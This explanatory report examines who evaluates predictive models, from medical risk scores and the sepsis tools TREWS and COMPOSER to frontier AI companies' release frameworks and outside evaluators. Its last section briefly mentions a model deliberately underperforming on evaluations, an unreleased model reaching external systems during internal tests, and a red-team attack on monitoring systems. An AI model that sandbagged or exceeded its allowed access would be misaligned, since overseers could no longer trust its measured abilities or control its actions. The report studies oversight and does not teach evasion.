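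For medical AI, the comparison is often impossible because only the developers have tested the model. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* (Cai, Cai et al., 2024) identified 486 AI models in articles published up to July 2021 and found no independent external validation of any of them. Only the developers had validated models on outside data, and they reported the results in the same articles as the models.

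### Rival scores for blocked arteries

When several research groups build competing tools for the same task, researchers can test each group's claim that its tool is the best. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2022) did this in *Performance of the J-CTO score versus other risk scores*. The Japanese J-CTO score predicts how difficult it will be for doctors to use a wire to reopen a coronary artery that has been completely blocked for at least three months. Other groups have since published rival scores.

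Nearly all the rival scores had an AUC more than 5% higher than J-CTO's in the papers that introduced them. Researchers who had not developed the rival score made 33 comparisons. The rival was better by that margin in only eight of these, J-CTO was better in 13, and there was no clear difference in the other 12.

One score, PROGRESS CTO, accounts for much of this apparent reversal. Nine of J-CTO's 13 wins were against it, and its own developers had not found it more accurate than J-CTO. Without it, 22 comparisons remain, of which the other rivals won six and J-CTO four. These rivals lost most of their advantage but were not worse than J-CTO. One of them, CT-RECTOR, kept its lead, winning four of its six independent comparisons and losing none.

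### New methods in computational science

Researchers who invent methods for analysing data usually compare them with existing methods in the same paper. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, examined 55 papers on methods that sort cases into categories, such as types of tumour. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that its new method did worse than existing ones. The other 12 only compared existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner.

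Only slightly more than a third of the 43 papers claimed that the new method was generally more accurate. The rest said that it performed about as well as competing methods, often with some other advantage such as speed. The absence of failures doesn't prove that anyone distorted a comparison, because researchers rarely publish a method that turned out badly. But a reader who sees only the successes will still overrate new methods. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams that try the same useless idea. Eight get poor results and give up. The other two publish, one after getting a good result by luck and the other after adjusting the method until it looks good.

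Their remedy is the neutral comparison study, whose main purpose is to compare methods. Its authors are reasonably neutral and choose the methods, data and measures rationally. Neutrality is a matter of degree. Somebody who published a competing method six months ago is less neutral than a consultant who has used several of the methods for years.

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, tested whether new methods still beat older ones in other researchers' studies. They studied methods for cleaning up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. Suppose the inventors of method B report that it beats the older method A. Another team later introduces method C and compares it with both. That team wants C to win but has no particular reason to favour B over A, so its comparison of A and B is fairly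 neutral. Both papers compare A and B, so a general improvement in methods over time cannot explain a change in the result.

New methods won 18 of 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced them. When neutral researchers later compared the same pairs of methods, the new ones won 64% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win about 50%, so the inventors were often right that they had made progress but exaggerated how reliably their methods would win.

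These percentages don't measure how large the wins were. If two methods are almost equally good, a tiny change in performance can turn a win into a loss. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected the others to be too favourable. Buchka and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how he read unclear graphs. Boulesteix, who had argued publicly for neutral comparisons eight years earlier, was also a co-author of this study, so the team had a view about the answer before it began.

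### Swapping two papers' tests

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied how much the test itself matters. They ran all the tests themselves to keep the evaluator the same. They chose two methods for grouping cancer patients and two for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. After reproducing each method's original results, they tested it with the data, rival methods and measures from the paper on the other method of the same kind.

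| Method | In its own paper's test | In the other paper's test |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus (cancer groups) | Clearly better than its three rivals | Among the three worst on one measure and no better than average on others |
| NEMO (cancer groups) | Best or near the best | Still ahead of its rivals |
| SFMEB (gene activity) | Best in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every rival in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg (gene activity) | Good in most settings | Behind every rival in 10 of 15 settings |

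Three of the four methods did worse in the other paper's test, even though the same disinterested people ran both tests. The choice of data had a larger effect than the choice of rival methods or measures. Even the way the data were prepared determined how well PINSPlus did. Both papers used patient records from the same public source, and all ten cancers in NEMO's test also appeared in PINSPlus's. PINSPlus did well on nine of those ten with the data as prepared for its own paper, but poorly with the data as prepared for NEMO's.

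NEMO was the only method that held up. Its authors had tested it with a design from a comparison study they had published earlier, so they could not adapt the test to NEMO after seeing the results. This fits the idea that fixing a test in advance makes the results more dependable, but it is only one case.

The experiment doesn't show why the inventors chose the data they did. They may have picked data that suited their method, or designed the method for that sort of data. SFMEB, for instance, avoids a step called normalisation, which can go wrong when samples differ greatly. The paper that introduced SFMEB included such samples but the other paper did not, so the second test did not measure SFMEB's main strength. Inventors may also be better at adjusting their method to new data. Nießl and colleagues kept settings from the original papers and acknowledge that the inventors might have chosen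 better ones.

They also found a mistake that had hurt the developers. Software used in the SFMEB paper had calculated some of the AUCs wrongly, which made the rival methods look better than they were. With the correct figures, SFMEB beat its rivals by more than the paper had claimed.

### Drug and device trials paid for by the manufacturer

The largest body of evidence on conflicts of interest in research concerns financial conflicts. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

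| Finding | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The product worked well | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the studies with other funding found that a product worked well, about 64% of sponsored studies would. The ratio for harms is too uncertain to rule out a large bias in either direction. The last row shows that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. Readers can avoid this last problem by checking the figures and ignoring the summary.

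Sponsored studies were at least as good as others by the usual standards of trial quality. They did equally well at assigning patients to treatments at random and following them up, and better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Cochrane concludes that the standard checklists for bias miss whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable. For example, a company could run a trial that meets every standard on the checklists but compares its treatment with a weak alternative.

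But companies might also get better results because they pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing psychiatric trials that tested the same sets of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The trials' recorded characteristics did not explain the difference, but publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was an important factor. Oostrom suggests that registering trials in advance may help. This is stronger evidence than the Cochrane ratios that the sponsor's stake matters, because it compares results for the same drugs under different sponsors.

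Estimates of the sponsorship effect vary a great deal with the method. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reported an odds ratio of 4.05 for outcomes that favoured the sponsor. If half of other studies were favourable, this ratio would mean that 80% of sponsored studies were, compared with the 64% implied by the later review. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives an odds ratio of 2.9, but it compares trials that companies funded alone with trials that they funded jointly with others. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by companies alone and still did in 80% of those funded jointly.

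### How much of a typical drop could be bias

Drug trials and counts of winning methods cannot be converted into a change in AUC, but the other comparisons can, at least roughly.

| Evidence | Comparison | Difference in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| *External validation of new risk prediction models is infrequent* | Later tests by overlapping authors and by different authors | 0.01 |
| Tufts registry | Tests in the original paper and tests by different authors elsewhere | about 0.03 |
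| Singh and colleagues | Designers' studies and independent studies of violence tools | about 0.09 |

A medical risk model's AUC typically falls by about 0.05 when different authors test it on new patients. Based on the first two rows, the authorship effect would account for between a fifth and a half of that drop. Conflicts of interest could account for less, or even none of it, because developers may also know their model better or test it on more suitable patients.

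It could also be larger, because these comparisons leave out any bias in the original figure. For example, if developers choose the best of several models, its inflated score will probably fall even when they retest it themselves. The Tufts results suggest that this inflation is usually modest. The median loss was equivalent to about 0.01 in closely related patients, where distribution shift should be small. That figure may be too low, since some of those tests used a set-aside part of the developers' own data.

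A conflict of interest could explain at most roughly 0.02 to 0.04 of a typical 0.05 drop. This range is the sum of 0.01 for an inflated original figure and an authorship effect of 0.01 to 0.03, and it assumes that every advantage the developers had came from their stake in the result. The true figure is probably closer to 0.01 or 0.02, with differences between patients accounting for most of the rest.

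The estimates disagree partly because they compare different things. The Tufts figure includes anything that affects a validation before the first paper is published, whereas the 2015 review covers only later tests. People score the violence tools, so a designer's training and supervision can improve accuracy in a way that isn't possible with a fixed formula. The designers' studies also covered a different mix of tools, and chance may have exaggerated the gap because only 12 samples came from designers.

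None of these estimates comes from companies that sell AI. Most developers of the medical models were researchers who published their formulas for others to use, so they had their reputations at stake but often little money. A software vendor may have much more to gain and can keep poor results private, so its figures could be more inflated. The drug trials suggest that a sponsor's money affects results, but they do not show how many points of AUC a buyer should subtract from a vendor's reported figure.

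## Academic medical centers that validate their own models

A hospital that buys its sepsis model from Epic loses little by publishing poor results, but a university hospital that builds its own model has more at stake. Its employees write the software, use it on the wards, and publish the study of whether it works. The university may also own part of the company that sells the model, because American universities usually own what their employees invent and often license it to a start-up in exchange for shares.

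A hospital that uses its own sepsis model has a better reason than most vendors to look for faults, because a bad model wastes its nurses' time and may miss patients who are dying. It can also test the model on live patients, which outside researchers can rarely do. But a favourable paper brings the hospital grants, prestige and possibly money from a spin-off. Johns Hopkins and UC San Diego have each built a sepsis model, and teams at both reported lower mortality linked to its use. Both teams included people with a financial interest in the model.

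### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, the company that sells it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports two years of results from five hospitals, two academic and three community. TREWS had a sensitivity of 82% and raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters. Clinicians recorded a judgement on 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts. That rate is higher than hospitals have measured for Epic's model, but it relies on the judgement of clinicians who had just received the alerts, not of reviewers who had never seen them.

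The claim about deaths comes from Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022). *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before antibiotic treatment began. It compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. Every patient was in a hospital that used TREWS, so the study did not compare care with the system and care without it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative difference of 18.7%.

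Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and their decisions could produce a difference in mortality even if the alerts had no effect. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis are split evenly between well-staffed wards, where 10% die, and short-staffed wards, where 15% die. Staff promptly confirm 80% of alerts on the well-staffed wards and 40% on the short-staffed wards.

| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
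|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompt confirmation** | 600 | 70 | 11.7% |
| **No prompt confirmation** | 400 | 55 | 13.8% |

In this example, mortality is 15% lower with prompt confirmation even though the alert saved nobody. Statistical adjustment removes such a difference only if the hospital's records capture its cause, and records describe a patient's blood pressure much better than nurses' workload. In *Transforming sepsis management*, Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025) also argue that the lack of a group without TREWS and possible confounding limit any causal conclusion. They add that later analyses criticized the exclusion of false detections and of patients who had received antibiotics before the alert.

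According to the study's unusually complete disclosures, Johns Hopkins University owned equity in Bayesian Health, and the university, Saria and fellow researcher Katharine Henry were entitled to revenue under a licence agreement. The university had reviewed and approved this arrangement under its own conflict-of-interest policy.

Later accounts dropped some of the study's caution. The company and the university announced the results together, and the version in MLO, *Bayesian Health and Johns Hopkins University announce results that associate lives saved*, uses both "associated" for the reductions in mortality and the phrase "showing patient lives saved". *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), which has no evident interest in the product, calls the study a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". Papareddy and colleagues explain why the design cannot establish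 cause, but a few paragraphs later they write that TREWS "demonstrated mortality benefit".

### A criterion missed and a device cleared

A later test of TREWS had stricter rules. In April 2026, the FDA cleared Bayesian Health to sell the system as a medical device and published the company's summary of its evidence (FDA, 2026). The test covered 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, which the summary does not name. Physicians who did not know the computer's result reviewed the records of every patient whom computerized screening had not ruled out, and decided who had sepsis and when it began.

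The company had decided in advance that, to pass, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity passed, at 89.5% (88.8% to 90.2%). Sensitivity failed, with 185 of 233 septic encounters flagged, or 79.4% (74.2% to 84.6%). The FDA cleared the device anyway, based on what the summary calls the "totality of device performance", including how often individual flags were right (221 of 1,895, or 11.7%). According to the summary, this figure was low because patients were included whether or not a doctor suspected sepsis, and only about 3% had it.

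This result is less damaging to the developers than a missed criterion might sound. Sensitivity was 79.4% in a test with outside scrutiny, compared with their earlier figure of 82%, and chance could easily explain the difference. The share of correct alerts fell much further, from about a third to 11.7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the later test scored every repeated flag on a patient separately. When each encounter is counted once, TREWS correctly flagged 185 encounters with sepsis and wrongly flagged 784 without it, so about one in five flagged encounters was a true case.

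The test still does not establish that the device gives early warning. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some of the 185 successes may have come too late to warn anyone. The device's inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice. Epic's first model used similar inputs, which meant its predictions could reflect what doctors already suspected. The summary gives no result for flags raised before treatment.

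The test also did not measure deaths, but CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* cited the 2022 finding that patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts. Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device. Medicare makes such payments to hospitals that use a new technology, so a hospital whose university owns shares in the company could now benefit from both the payments and the shares.

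### COMPOSER at UC San Diego

COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next four hours. If a patient differs too much from those in its training data, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score, which reduces false alarms. UC San Diego began using it in two emergency departments in December 2022, where it sent alerts to nurses.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. Both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time, so no group of patients went without it during the second period. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate what mortality would have been without it, accounting for season, trends over time, COVID-19, the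 number of patients in the department and how ill they were.

| | Before | Expected after, without COMPOSER | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality among patients with sepsis | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients with sepsis per day | 7.2 | | 7.9 |
| Sepsis deaths per day | 0.74 | | 0.75 |

The reported effect is the difference between the model's estimate of 11.4% mortality and the observed 9.5%. This is 1.9 percentage points, a 17% relative reduction, or 22 lives in five months. More than half of the difference comes from the model's estimate that mortality would otherwise have risen. Observed mortality fell by 0.8 points, or about nine lives, and chance could easily produce a fall of that size among 1,152 patients.

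The researchers had a good reason to adjust, because the second period ran from December to April and sepsis patients do worse in winter. But they fitted the model to less than two years of monthly figures, some from the pandemic, and had only about five months to compare with its forecast. Different reasonable choices about trend and season might have changed the 11.4% forecast enough to matter, since the actual figure is just below its 95% confidence interval of 9.8% to 13.0%.

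The last two rows of the table, calculated from the study's counts, show that the hospitals recorded 11% more sepsis patients per day after the launch, while deaths per day barely changed. Winter infections could explain the extra patients, in which case holding deaths steady would be an achievement. Alternatively, the alerts may have led staff to find or treat milder cases, which is the same weakness as in the before-and-after study that Epic cited. UC San Diego's definition of sepsis required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The typical severity of illness was the same in both periods, which is evidence against a large influx of mild cases but does not rule out a small one.

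The evidence that care changed is better. The share of patients who received the full recommended set of early treatments rose from 48.3% to 53.4%, with increases at both hospitals. Mortality fell significantly at the "safety net" hospital, which treats many poorer patients, but not at the specialist centre. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that the specialist centre's patients may have had too many other illnesses for faster treatment to help. They also point out that staff may have followed the alerts more closely because they knew they were being observed.

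Boussina and colleagues suggest that the alerts worked through the nurses' responses. When a nurse answered an alert with "will notify MD immediately", patients received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than when the nurse closed the alert without answering. Antibiotics also came about 13 hours sooner when the nurse answered "no infection suspected", though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Whether an alert was answered may partly reflect how attentive the nurse was or how obvious the case was, and the same problem affects the TREWS comparison.

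### Who stood to gain from COMPOSER

UC San Diego Health's *Study* (2024), a news release, discloses that four of the study's eleven authors had co-founded a company, Healcisio, to commercialise tools of this kind. They included the first two authors and Shamim Nemati, a senior member of the team. The hospital also had an interest, since its Jacobs Center for Health Innovation helped to fund the study. The centre's executive director, Christopher Longhurst, was a co-author and also the chief medical officer and chief digital officer of the health system whose hospitals the study assessed.

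None of this shows that anyone distorted the analysis. The researchers write that their design does "not allow definitive causal inferences" and call for randomised trials in several hospitals. The news release says the algorithm "resulted in a 17% reduction in mortality". Healcisio has since renamed itself Clairyon. In a partnership announcement, the data company SEQSTER advertises Clairyon's "proven 17% reduction in sepsis mortality" and a plan to save 50,000 more lives. The claim became firmer as it passed from the researchers to the hospital to the companies, with no new evidence on deaths.

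### Whether outsiders have tested either model

No published study by researchers unconnected with the developers appears to have measured the accuracy of the current TREWS or of COMPOSER, or their effect on deaths.

The closest attempt for TREWS involved TREWScore, a 2015 forerunner that predicted septic shock in intensive care with a reported AUC of 0.83. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022), in *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, tried to set it up at the university hospital in Utrecht. Of its 54 candidate inputs, 31 were ready to use and seven needed only a change of units. The team had to construct another 14 from other data and extract one from written notes. They could not reproduce the last, the time since a patient's first organ failure, because the original paper had not defined it clearly. Sepsis was also less common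 in Utrecht, occurring in 14% of intensive care stays compared with 32% in the American training data, and shock typically began after 44 hours instead of 20.

The team gave up before measuring the score's accuracy because it decided that the likely benefit did not justify the work. Three of its members worked for SkylineDx, a diagnostics company, so the team had some commercial ties of its own. Their experience is weak evidence about today's TREWS, but it shows why independent validation may not happen even when a developer has published the method and nobody refuses access.

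COMPOSER's developers tested it at a second academic center. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, they used data from 515,720 patients across the two centers and counted an alarm as correct only if it came between four and 48 hours before sepsis began, a demanding rule that gives no credit for late alarms. By this measure, the AUC in emergency departments was 0.94. But the same team built the model and ran the test, so the validation was external but not independent.

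In *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?*, Gabriel Wardi, one of the COMPOSER authors, said that finding out whether other sites could achieve similar results was "a big goal of ours". Later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, a multicenter study, uses COMPOSER's scores to sort patients into groups and assumes the scores are accurate. Clinical Trials Arena reports a controlled trial of a Clairyon product with 66 physicians, but the product was a language model that advises on sepsis care, and the trial again took place in UC San Diego's emergency departments.

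A university's model can be tested at other institutions. Duke University built a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch, and *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes its validation on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

### What universities have to disclose

Federal disclosure rules focus on researchers and leave most of the judgement to their employer. ProPublica's *Dollars for Profs* (2019), a database of professors' outside interests, explains that an institution must report a financial relationship to the National Institutes of Health if the institution itself determines that the relationship could affect the funded research. The University of Miami's *Conflict of Interest Key Personnel* (2024), for example, lists a researcher's shareholding once the university has decided that the holding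 is related to the research and amounts to a conflict.

A university that owns shares in a spin-off may therefore have to decide whether its own professor's shares in the same company are a problem. These rules don't require the university to publish its own holding, though Johns Hopkins published its holding in the TREWS papers. UC San Diego's release says only that Healcisio's founders formed the company "in compliance with" university policy, so it doesn't show whether the university owns a stake.

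Disclosing a financial interest at least gives readers a reason to examine a study's design more closely. It doesn't make up for the lack of a comparison group, and both mortality studies would have the same weaknesses if nobody involved had owned shares.

### How many hospitals test models on their own patients

A hospital that buys one of these models could validate it locally. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey to measure how many do. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, most of them supplied by the company that made their record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. About 40% of all hospitals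 therefore both used a predictive model and had checked its accuracy locally.

Hospitals were more likely to run these tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed models of their own. Hospitals with the least money and expertise, which depend most on vendors' claims, were therefore the least likely to test.

Federal figures for 2024 look better. About 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI, and of those, roughly four in five said they had evaluated it for accuracy and three in four for bias. The two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable, and both are self-reported by hospitals. A hospital could answer "yes" after studying 40,000 admissions or after a few hours of checks in a spreadsheet. It could also answer "yes" after evaluating a model its own staff had built, so the survey figures overstate the amount of independent validation.

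### Local testing or shared laboratories

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that each hospital should test a model on its own data before using it and repeat the test at intervals. They argue this because a model's accuracy varies between hospitals, as it did for Epic's, and can change over time. For purchased software, local validation also means that people who didn't build the model test it.

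Small hospitals see too few cases to validate a model quickly, even with better software. A hospital needs about 92 patients with sepsis to estimate a sensitivity of around 60% to within ten percentage points. One that treats five a month would need a year and a half of data for a single test, and by then the model or the patients may have changed.

Shah, Halamka and colleagues (2024), in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, propose shared laboratories with large datasets and specialist staff, which would test models and report how well the models perform for different kinds of patients. A hospital with no data scientists could read the report, and vendors would not have to repeat the same tests for thousands of customers.

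Critics object that the institutions best placed to run such laboratories also build and sell AI. Republican members of Congress raised this concern with the FDA in 2024, when the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include large technology companies and leading academic medical centers, was promoting the laboratories. Saria, the founder of Bayesian Health, co-wrote the proposal with leaders from Stanford, Duke and the Mayo Clinic, all of which develop models. Officials from the FDA and ONC, the health department's technology office, were also co-authors, though they might have ended up overseeing the laboratories.

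Supporters can fairly answer that almost nobody else has the patient records and staff needed for testing. A laboratory could also refuse to test its own institution's models or those of any company in which the institution holds shares. That would deal with the most direct conflict, but a small group of universities testing one another's products might still be lenient in the hope of the same treatment. Publishing the methods and full results of every test would make leniency easier to detect.

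Michael Pencina of Duke and Nigam Shah of Stanford co-wrote both papers, and the two proposals are less opposed than they look. A shared laboratory can tell a small hospital that a model performs poorly everywhere, but the hospital still needs some local data to learn how a good model will perform on its own patients.

### Review committees inside hospitals

A hospital that builds its own models can at least keep the builders from approving them. Duke Health set up a committee for this purpose, which Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022) describe in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models*. A team that wants to use a model with patients must register it and then bring evidence to the committee at a series of checkpoints. The model first runs silently, producing scores that don't affect care. It then goes into limited use so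 the team can measure its effects, and then into general use. The committee decides whether the model may move from each stage to the next.

Of the five powers a developer can hold, committee review takes away the decision on release and some control over the test. The builders still produce most of the evidence, and they work for the same employer as the reviewers, which may want the model to succeed. The committee does not control what a spin-off company later tells its customers.

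UC San Diego had some similar safeguards. Boussina and colleagues obtained approval from the university's research ethics board and from a committee that coordinates quality improvement projects. Physicians then reviewed COMPOSER's silent alerts before the launch, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. After the launch, the team checked the model's sensitivity and PPV every two weeks and planned to retrain it if they fell too far. These are sensible precautions against a model that stops working, but the team that built COMPOSER also monitored it.

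No published study appears to have measured whether such committees make hospitals' claims about their own models more accurate. Accounts of the committees describe their procedures and give the number of models reviewed. A committee could collect this evidence by having its own statistician rerun each team's analysis on patient data the team had never seen, and recording both results.

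## What AI companies' published records show about who evaluates

Frontier developers have internal review committees much like those at hospitals. At OpenAI, senior safety staff form a Safety Advisory Group, which can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The people who produce the evidence, review it and decide on release all work for the company that wants to sell the model. Outsiders can add evidence on terms the companies have partly published.

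### How a company decides to release a model

OpenAI's staff first test what a new model can do in areas such as biology and hacking, then compare the results with two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model with High capability could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new ways. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development. Staff therefore test the safeguards too, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI summarises the evidence in a system card when it releases the model.

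OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that OpenAI doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a release followed the rule. OpenAI's leaders may also decide without the advisory group, although the board can reverse their decision. Under the version of Anthropic's policy in force in 2025, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the decision. They shared the decision and the underlying reports with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

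A company can also rewrite the framework it uses to judge itself. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release partly on the grounds that it adds little risk beyond what competitors have already released. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained its reasons at length. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal tests. OpenAI had also paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened safeguards. Such changes can be sensible, but they make it harder to hold a company to its earlier promises.

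Under its new policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports with some redactions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* states the aim of having credible independent parties review them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request such a review and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects, which takes some of the choice of evaluator away from management. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

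### What outside evaluators can test, and for how long

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. In the first, an outside team uses its own methods to test an early version of a model. For GPT-5, teams working on biology and hacking received versions with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the model's written reasoning. That reasoning can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming when its answers alone might not.

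The second kind is a review of OpenAI's own methods. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained copies to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders have the computing power to run this experiment themselves, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. This makes good use of limited outside expertise, but the developer still runs the test.

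In the third kind, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. A panel of biology experts worked through their own scenarios with a version of GPT-5 that answers any request, then scored how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, they can examine everything and retrain the model. Evaluators often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks. UK AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research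 had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Evaluators need time to draw out a model's full abilities. OpenAI cites a UK AISI test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A team with only a few days may have to stop long before its results level off.

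Outside evaluators can get longer access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But this exercise tested the company's defences rather than a model awaiting release, for which every extra week of testing may delay the launch.

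Charnock and colleagues argue that with better access, evaluators would miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms, because they could recheck alarming results. They acknowledge drawbacks for the company, including the risk of leaking ways around a model's safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, expects rising security requirements to make outside access harder.

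Good access can also make outsiders more dependent on the developer. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI asks companies for regular technical discussions, advice on elicitation and the results of internal evaluations, which it uses for calibration. But a team that already knows the company's results may stop looking for mistakes once its own results agree.

### Who controls publication

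Outside evaluators who work with OpenAI sign nondisclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, citing confidentiality and factual accuracy. Reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have come out after such reviews. However, the contract clause OpenAI quotes requires written approval before any publication and does not limit refusals to those two reasons. OpenAI does not say how many reports it has refused or changed.

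The contract also treats output from unreleased models as confidential, including output from versions of a model that the public never gets. The most informative tests of a model's dangers often use a version without safeguards, which a company has good reason never to release. Evaluators may therefore need special permission to publish those results even after the product is on sale. The contract's terms are also confidential, so OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing excerpts. According to one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets.

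METR negotiated more freedom for a pilot in early 2026, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one on the industry. No company had the right to approve the public report, but each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments.

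The companies kept other forms of control. Each could redact its own non-public information, and METR publicly noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Each could also withdraw without announcement until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then left.

METR is unusually frank about how its need for good relations affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Most careful authors would leave out such claims, but they might apply the same standard to flattering ones. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

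*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* states that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic Risk Report in 2026, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of an internal review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says the Risk Report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see. Readers had to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, though this is still better than trusting Anthropic's alone.

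### Who pays the evaluators

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. According to its *Our norms*, Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate and refuses any fee contingent on the outcome. These rules prevent a company from buying a particular finding, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract.

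METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from frontier companies' employees. Most of its funding comes from donations, including from foundations and the UK's AI Security Institute. But the companies give it significant amounts of free model access, which it uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a company withdrew this access, METR's work would become more expensive, and some of that work could be impossible if the company also refused early access.

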